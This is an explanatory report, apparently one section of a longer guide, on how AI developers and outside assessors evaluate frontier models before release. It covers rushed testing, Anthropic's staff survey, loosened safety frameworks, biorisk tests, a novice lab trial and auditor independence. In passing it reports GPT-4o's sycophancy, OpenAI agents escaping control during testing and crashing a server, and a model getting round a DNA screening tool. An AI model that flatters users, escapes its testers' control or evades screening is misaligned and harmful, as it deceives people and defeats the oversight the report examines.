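A shorter test isn't necessarily a weaker one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report, says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. A version that differs little from one it has already tested may need only a few days of testing. But automated tests did not catch the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released ten days after publishing the framework.

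In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also acknowledged that staff working under time pressure had used the model to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant risk in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But it warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

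The immediate explanation here is rushed testing. In the invented example, rushing would make the test catch fewer dangerous models. No developer has published how much its detection rate falls when it shortens its testing, so the size of the effect is unknown. A company's self-interest may still cause the rush, because the company chooses its own launch date, usually with competitors in mind.

The team that tested a model before release could continue testing for six weeks afterwards and count the serious problems it finds, to measure how much the earlier testing missed. An outsider could check whether the company's interest in releasing the model affected the testing by comparing the original test plan with the tests the company ran. A team that was only short of time would drop the slowest tests, whatever they were likely to show. Dropping the tests most likely to delay the launch while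 keeping slower ones would suggest that the company's interest influenced the choice.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 also shows in unusual detail how the company handled disagreement among its own staff. One of its thresholds at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, each with a limit below which it could be confident that a model was not close. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of these limits. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, using an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a 300-times speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. On a broader set of research tasks, the model scored 0.61 against a limit of 0.60.

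High scores on short tasks don't prove that a model can replace a researcher, and Anthropic reasonably concluded that the tests had become too easy. But it then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Unlike the tests, the survey had no threshold set in advance, so Anthropic had to interpret the staff's opinions afterwards.

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether the model, given improvements to its tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarised the result as 0 of 16.

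Anthropic had a reason to contact the five, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the company followed up selectively with staff whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but because Anthropic rechecked only the five, its follow-up could only lower the count.

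METR also thought the wording might have nudged staff towards lower answers. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while putting the chance at 45%. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

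The conclusion was still probably right. METR agreed that the model could not automate research, though it relied on its own tests and on several months of public use without credible reports of the model doing so. Anthropic also published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in the same system card, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dissent.

Anthropic also had less to gain from a low count than a reader might assume. Crossing the threshold would have required security that it already had in place and a report on the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own, which it wrote anyway. A cautious explanation is that staff expected the model to fall below the threshold and therefore looked for mistakes only in the answers that surprised them. Such an error still favours release whenever staff expect a model to be safe.

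In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thinks that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the company's process is breaking down and may give the wrong answer for a later model. METR later found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, which makes this concern more serious.

Anthropic could test how much the follow-up mattered by having an interviewer who did not know the original answers speak to all 16 people, then counting the changes in each direction. If the higher answers fell as often as before and the lower ones hardly moved, the follow-up had only corrected mistakes. If answers moved both ways, the one-sided check had biased the total. Anthropic could also give half the staff a neutrally worded survey.

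In the same system card, Anthropic made a threshold for biological weapons harder to reach. The threshold applied to a trial in which experts with doctorates used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical mistakes. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important warning sign. It lowered this to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts, and said it believed the new figure better represented the obstacles users would face in carrying out a complex protocol in the physical world.

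The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 mistakes. But a later model whose users averaged 3 would trigger the old warning and not the new one. The new figure may well be more accurate. Anthropic gave both figures, so readers can apply the old one to later models if the company runs the trial under the same conditions each time. So far the conditions have varied, with participants given two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

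### Results with and without safeguards

How dangerous a model appears also depends on which version the developer reports on. Tests with safeguards show what users can get from the released product, while tests without them show what the model could do for someone who got around them. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 80 of 100 attempts without its filters and in 4 of 100 with them. Someone who saw only the result with filters would not know how much depended on them, and someone who saw only the result without filters would think the product far more dangerous than it was.

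In published tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured refusals with the cyber safeguards on, while the British institute measured attacks outside the task with the cyber filters off. Each result is useful, but because the tasks differ, comparing them doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced the danger.

Anthropic's method for testing Opus 4.6 leaned towards caution. The company tested several versions of the model, some without safeguards, and based its final assessment of capabilities on the highest score that any version achieved. This makes a dangerous ability harder to miss, and a company trying to make its model look harmless would not choose this method. However, most other results in the system card come from the released version, so readers have to check which version produced each number.

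Developers sometimes release a model without publishing a safety report. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, criticised companies for using technical definitions to justify not publishing safety reports, and for publishing others months late.

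A developer may leave out a test result because it lacked time, feared helping attackers or wanted to avoid bad publicity, and readers of the published document cannot tell which. An outsider with the full list of tests and their results could learn more by comparing the unpublished results with the published ones. Lack of time or care could explain the gaps if the two sets were about equally reassuring. If the unpublished results were consistently worse, and had not been withheld to keep dangerous details private, the developer's self-interest would be the more likely cause.

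### Rules that developers loosened

A company can also make release easier by changing its own rules. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its original safety framework, under which it had said it would not release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards was above "medium". Under the new framework, it can release a model that reaches the High threshold if the safeguards are sufficient. The change is smaller than it appears, because the new threshold applies to what the model can do without safeguards.

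Other changes did remove checks. Before releasing a model, OpenAI no longer assesses whether the model could manipulate people on a large scale, for instance to swing an election. The company relies instead on rules for users and on monitoring after release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated its framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Another researcher, with no connection to the company, told Goldman and Kahn that the change on manipulation was reasonable because this risk is hard to measure before release.

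Under the most disputed clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By its own conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly admit the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

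The argument for such a clause is sound. In the invented example, a dangerous model does 50 units of harm, but if a similar one is already available, a second adds less harm, so society should tolerate a greater chance of danger. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. If several developers adopted the clause, each could lower its standards a little after another had done so, and all would end up less careful than any had intended. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called the new framework part of a "race to the bottom".

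*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reaches the conclusion in its title. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, praises the new version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for its attention to misalignment inside the company. But the post also describes the framework as not much of a commitment, because the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

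In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months and which explain more about the risks than its system cards do.

The timing gives some support to self-interest as an explanation. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had written in the Opus 4.6 system card that models in the near future would very probably cross its threshold for automated research. A company has more to lose from a promise to pause when its models are close to the limit. But Anthropic may also have come to believe that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. Its public statements don't show which reason mattered more, because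 a company acting for either reason would make the same argument.

Developers also rewrite their rules to make them stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also applying tougher safeguards, so a change made near a threshold is not suspicious in itself.

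A researcher could collect every published version of developers' safety policies and have people classify each change as stricter or looser without knowing when the company made it. The researcher would then check how close the company's best model was to the relevant limit at the time. If companies were correcting errors, the changes should go in both directions, and if they had drafted the rules in a rush, the rules should be vague more often than lenient. If companies mostly loosened the limits that their models were about to reach and tightened others, it would be hard to deny that their interest in release had influenced the changes. Internal drafts would add evidence by showing whether anyone had proposed a change before seeing the test results.

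### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made the most direct public accusation that a developer put its own interest ahead of safety. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

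California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which under Californian law is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

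OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

No court has ruled on these allegations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents Bonta cites. In these incidents, the article says, OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count is a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with other developers, because a company that looked less carefully or reported less would have a lower count.

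The suit concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so it doesn't directly show a lean in decisions about release. If the state proved its claim about the company's culture, that would matter for release decisions too, because many of the same managers set the priorities for both. OpenAI's published timeline fits error at least as well as it fits such a lean, since staff saw warning signs in May and June and did not understand them. It also fits haste, since OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days after the agents crashed a server.

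Court proceedings could produce better evidence than any published so far. The state can demand internal messages and plans, which might show whether anyone proposed stronger isolation or monitoring before July and, if so, why managers turned it down. If they refused because of cost or delay, that would support Bonta. If nobody proposed it, the failure would look more like a lack of foresight.

### What drug trials suggest

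Medicine has far better evidence on whether a financial interest affects results. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and other funders pay for trials of similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues made this comparison in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. The review drew on 75 papers that together covered thousands of studies of drugs and medical devices.

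Studies funded by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independently funded studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 in 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

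The reviewers did not find the sponsored studies worse on the usual measures of quality, and found them better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The difference must therefore come from something a standard check of methods misses. A company might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, choose the outcome on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It can defend each of these choices, much as a developer can defend stopping elicitation after a week. Part of the difference may also be innocent, because companies have reason to pay for large trials of the drugs they expect to work.

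The review's evidence on safety, the closest match to a capability evaluation, is less clear. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be a large bias, no bias, or a tendency to report more harm. The drug evidence therefore supports the claim that sponsorship affects findings about benefits and how researchers sum up their work, but it doesn't establish that sponsorship leads them to understate harms.

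Drug trials differ from AI testing in other ways too. A drug company wants its trial to show that the drug works, while an AI developer can have reasons to want either a low or a high score. A low score on a hacking test makes release easier, but a high one helps sell the model to customers who work in security. A drug company also has to persuade a regulator, who sees the data and can refuse approval. An AI developer usually makes the decision itself, which leaves more room for bias. Many of the patients harmed by a bad drug are the company's own customers and can sue it, but the victims of a weapon built with an AI model may have no connection to the developer.

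The largest difference is in the number of cases. The AI evidence consists of a few episodes that came to light because a company confessed, staff talked to journalists or something went wrong. Such episodes would exist even if developers' judgement were fair on average, and the releases that developers held back are evidence against a lean towards release. Nobody has a full list of release decisions, so nobody can calculate how common either outcome is.

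A study like Cochrane's would need developers' staff and people with no stake in the release to assess many models separately, with the same access, methods and time. Both groups would record their methods before they began. If each group cleared models that the other rejected equally often, error would explain the differences. If the disagreements disappeared when both groups had more time, haste would explain them. If the developers' staff still cleared more models, their stake in the release would be the most likely explanation, but researchers would also have to rule out that the staff cleared more because they knew the models better.

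Such a study would take a long time, because it would need many assessments and only a handful of companies release frontier models. Suppose 50% of one group's assessments were favourable and about 64% of the other's, a gap as large as the one in the drug trials' findings of benefit. By a standard calculation, detecting that gap would take roughly 200 assessments by each group, though fewer if both groups assessed the same models.

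## What domain experts add

Assessors with no stake in a release can still misjudge a model if they lack relevant experience, such as growing viruses, defending networks or treating suicidal patients. Few AI engineers have this experience, so developers and outside assessors bring in specialists.

### What specialists do at each step

Specialists can describe how harm would come about and which part of an attack usually defeats people, which is where a model's help matters most. In biology, much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Some of it is physical skill that people learn only by doing. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that sceptics think this skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory are major obstacles that existing tests don't fully measure. If the sceptics are right, a high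 score on a written test is weak evidence of danger.

Specialists also write tests that resemble real work. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that many questions in one common set read like a science quiz. In another set, models had to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists wrote around practical problems, was much more informative.

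Judging a model's answers takes expertise too. In April 2026, three scientists at SecureBio, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking with early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one exchange, the model was given a research aim and a set of samples and asked to propose experiments. Its plan largely matched a study that scientists had already carried out but not published, a comparison an engineer could not have made. The SecureBio scientists also noticed that the model misread a paper and defended its mistake until someone corrected it, and that some of its refusals still contained useful information.

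High scores can look more alarming to an engineer than to a specialist. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without safeguards reliably found a way past one commercial screening tool. But the method was already known, and SecureBio judged that a malicious actor would find it inconvenient in practice.

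In cybersecurity, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 51%. From these and other results, Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This conclusion is more useful for deciding on safeguards than the percentages alone.

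A clinician would check whether a medical answer recognises an emergency and is as confident as the evidence allows, while a layperson might judge it by its tone or length (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026).

Finally, specialists take the tests themselves, so readers can compare a model's score with theirs. Without that comparison, a score of 40% could be poor or extraordinary.

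### OpenAI's expert panels

The outside experts who tested GPT-4 in 2023 looked for dangerous behaviour across many fields. Later, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish, using a helpful-only version of the model. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also recorded where it gave real help with a step and where it only summarised.

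OpenAI included the results in its overall assessment of both models. It says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it doesn't name a safeguard that it changed because of these panels. Outside reviews of its methods for gpt-oss led it to alter how it trained the model for testing, which is the clearest change it describes. It overruled its expert testers on the GPT-4o update. Developers clearly consult specialists, but there is much less public evidence that the specialists' findings change the safeguards.

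The panel's scores for novices were also estimates by experts, who had to imagine how a beginner would use the model's answers.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model or person can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes a situation, often with an image, and asks, for instance, which factors the researcher should change. SecureBio's version has 322 questions, which cover methods that could be used for both research and weapons but leave out openly hazardous material.

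Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. High scores are difficult because a person must select every correct answer to get a question right. If a question lists five statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 75% of the time would get all five right only about 24% of the time.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about twice the experts' average. *AI and biological risk*, a post on LessWrong, notes that AI had outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own areas. Scores have kept rising. The figures for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a tracker of published results.

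| Who took the test | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own speciality | 2025 | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |

The early version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to do so.

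Small differences between published scores may mean little, because developers use different versions of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version with slightly different questions. Google also left out the experts' scores, which the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 included. In November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still used the test but gave results only for the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%.

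Comparing models with experts becomes less useful once the models beat all of them. SecureBio has therefore written a harder test, World-Class Bio, with 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. But it is hard to find people to compare the models with at this level. The only expert who outscored the early version of GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

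Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. A model that can solve a virologist's problem on paper may not be able to help a beginner solve it in the lab.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that researchers at Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 76 participants access to the internet alone and 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

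The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a goal for each task but no protocol or human help, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the gene-therapy virus AAV. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

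The researchers had chosen completion of all three core tasks in advance as their primary endpoint, or main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

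The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and about 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Its members might welcome a finding that their products give novices little help. However, Hong and colleagues also published the results that pointed towards a benefit, and they say funders had no authority over the design.

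### Why a high score and a null result can both be true

The virology test and the trial measured different things. Experts wrote the test questions, so each one contained the relevant details in the right technical terms. The novices in the trial had to notice that something was wrong, decide what to ask and recognise a bad answer. When they tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. A virologist might have caught these errors, but a beginner could spend days following the incorrect advice.

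Physical skill mattered too. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. Novices may also have gotten less from the models than they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

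AI can also help with one step but barely change the primary endpoint, which is completing all three. The success rates for cell culture were 55.3% without AI and 68.8% with it. If one in ten people who passed that step then completed the other two, with or without AI, only 5.5% of the internet group and 6.9% of the AI group would finish all three. In groups of this size, that is about four people versus five.

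Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do. The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones can do more of the work themselves. Real attackers might also be more skilled than the participants. SecureBio's specialists thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

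A developer could therefore be wrong to treat a high test score as proof that novices can make weapons, or this trial as proof that they can't.

### What experts failed to predict

Specialists have a mixed record when they predict what AI will be able to do. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected this after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do it.

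The error matters because the same experts thought a deadly epidemic would be more likely once AI could pass this test. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most of the experts were wrong by years about when a model would pass. The superforecasters also misjudged the timing, so the mistake was not limited to specialists.

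Predictions about the novice trial erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters before the results came out.

| Median prediction of how many novices would complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
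| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, even for the group without AI. They may have forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be partly due to chance. Still, this is a reason for caution about OpenAI's panels, in which experts estimated how much a model would help a novice.

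The two surveys also suggest that experts may not react to a test result as they say they will. By the time of the second survey, o3 had matched the top team of virologists. If respondents had followed the earlier forecast, they would have put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 near 1.5%, but the median was still 0.3%. Different people answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps experts see passing a test as a weaker sign of serious danger once a model has done it.

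Goldfarb and colleagues cite research that helps explain this record. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts' intuitions are reliable when a field has regular patterns and the experts have had long practice with feedback. A virologist learns within days whether a change to an experiment worked. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AI progress or epidemics that AI helps cause. A developer therefore has more reason to trust a virologist's view of whether a protocol would work than the same person's estimate of when AI will become dangerous.

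### When experts disagree

Virologists can often settle a disagreement with an experiment, but psychiatrists judging a reply to a suicidal user usually can't, and they may disagree about what good care is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists with similar training and the same instructions rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors.

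The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the factor, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. The disagreements were also consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists rated the same response differently because each had a coherent but different approach to treatment.

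The study had only three raters, so it doesn't show how common such disagreement is. But if the raters differ because they approach treatment differently, averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement, and adding raters would not remove it. A developer that consulted just one of these psychiatrists could reach a different conclusion about its model depending on which one it chose.

### Few experts and little published evidence

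Assessments often rely on very few specialists, who have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release and narrowed its assessment as a result. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Those few people may learn less if the model refuses their requests. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off its external filters for biology, but the model itself still refused many requests. Because of these refusals, two of the three scientists had difficulty finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own areas of virology. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's experts had a version without these refusals.

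The public sees only part of what the experts find, partly because the details could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) generally recommends publishing high-level findings, but notes that even these may be too sensitive if they confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness.

Developers also leave out details that seem harmless. Ho and Berg give an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4. In a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk. That group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme, so outside experts could not check whether the threshold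 was reasonable.

Contracts also limit what assessors can disclose. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio says it does not let developers remove results to hide poor performance, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

### Whether paid experts share the developer's conflict of interest

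OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. An expert on a short contract, such as a virology professor, has much less to gain from a release than the company does, and may damage their reputation by missing a danger. The expert may still want further work or early access to models.

The developer's choice of experts may matter more than the fee. A company could choose honest people who happen to share its view of the risk, and the disagreement among psychiatrists shows how much that choice could affect the result. Even if every expert were impartial, the conclusion could still favour release, because the company also decides what to ask them, which version of the model they see and what their findings mean for its thresholds, as Anthropic did with the weaknesses that experts found in Claude Opus 5.5.

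Specialists can also have an incentive to overstate risks. People who work on biosecurity, for example, may gain funding and attention if others believe that AI makes biological attacks more likely.

A developer could reduce the problem by letting a professional body choose the panel and by publishing how much its members disagreed. A mental health panel would have to include clinicians with different approaches to treatment. The developer could withhold dangerous details and still report that, for example, two of five experts had opposed its conclusion.

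### Automated graders built on expert judgement

Because experts are scarce, some companies try to turn their judgement into a grader that can mark thousands of answers. Goldfarb and colleagues describe the process at Forum AI, one such company. It first interviews senior specialists about real AI answers to learn how they reach their conclusions. Staff then write up this reasoning as standards, which other experts use to label a set of answers. Finally, engineers adjust an AI judge to match those labels as closely as possible.

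They tested the method on news. Two experts classified the sources that AI answers cited, and their agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.81 against the agreed labels, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1. The experts' agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral was 0.72, and the judge scored 0.86.

The researchers also asked two AI coding systems to write their own standards without expert guidance. The expert-based judge's agreement with experts on which sources were bad was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the two systems. This suggests that a capable model doesn't work out experts' standards by itself. But the two systems had no expert-labelled examples and only one round of revision, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the experts' reasoning and how much from the extra examples.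 Even the expert-based judge's ratings of the overall quality of an answer's sources correlated only modestly with experts' ratings (0.37).

Forum AI has an interest in the method's success. Classifying a news source is also easier than judging a reply to a suicidal user. When its experts cannot agree, the company consults a larger group and, as a last resort, takes a majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single label can hide meaningful disagreement, and they plan to record that disagreement in future. If a developer used the current method for mental health, its judge could apply the majority's approach to every answer even if a substantial minority of psychiatrists thought some of those answers unsafe.

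An automated judge can apply experts' standards more often and more consistently than the experts could, which makes it valuable for routine checks. It can't easily replace experts in open-ended work, such as SecureBio's comparison of GPT-5.5's plan with an unpublished study. Someone had to think of making that comparison, and it depended on knowledge that was not yet in any marking scheme.

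## Whether outside assessors can be independent

An assessor can know a field thoroughly and still write the report the client wants. Some of the best evidence on how often this happens and how to prevent it comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, in which the researchers picked about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

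Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a common fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had wrongly cleared about half of all the plants. Many of the false figures fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their emissions, presumably because an accurate reading could now get them into trouble.

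Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused most of the false reports. But the researchers changed several things together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that clients can corrupt an audit when they choose and pay the auditor, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in AI. To please a client, an auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, which someone with the right instrument could check. An AI assessor can do so by asking an easier question or accepting weak evidence, and there may be no true figure to compare the result with.

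### How a developer can influence an assessor

The plants in Gujarat influenced their auditors mainly through money. An AI developer can also use access, approval of staff and control over publication.

An assessor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one if it also sells the developer something else. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

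Suppose a consultancy earned $5 million a year from assessing a developer and $100 million from other work with it. A harsh report could then cost the consultancy business worth 20 times the assessment fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could reply that it has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the assessment, but using a separate team doesn't remove the parent company's financial interest.

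A developer that controls access to its models can influence an assessor's report without asking for changes. It can withhold data that would have supported harsher findings, or give a critical assessor less time with the next model. Even unpaid assessors are vulnerable to this pressure, because they can do little of their work without access to frontier models.

The developer may also be able to reject individual assessors and decide which of its employees they can interview. Some screening is ordinary security practice, but the company could use these powers to keep out a known critic or steer interviews towards staff who agree with its managers.

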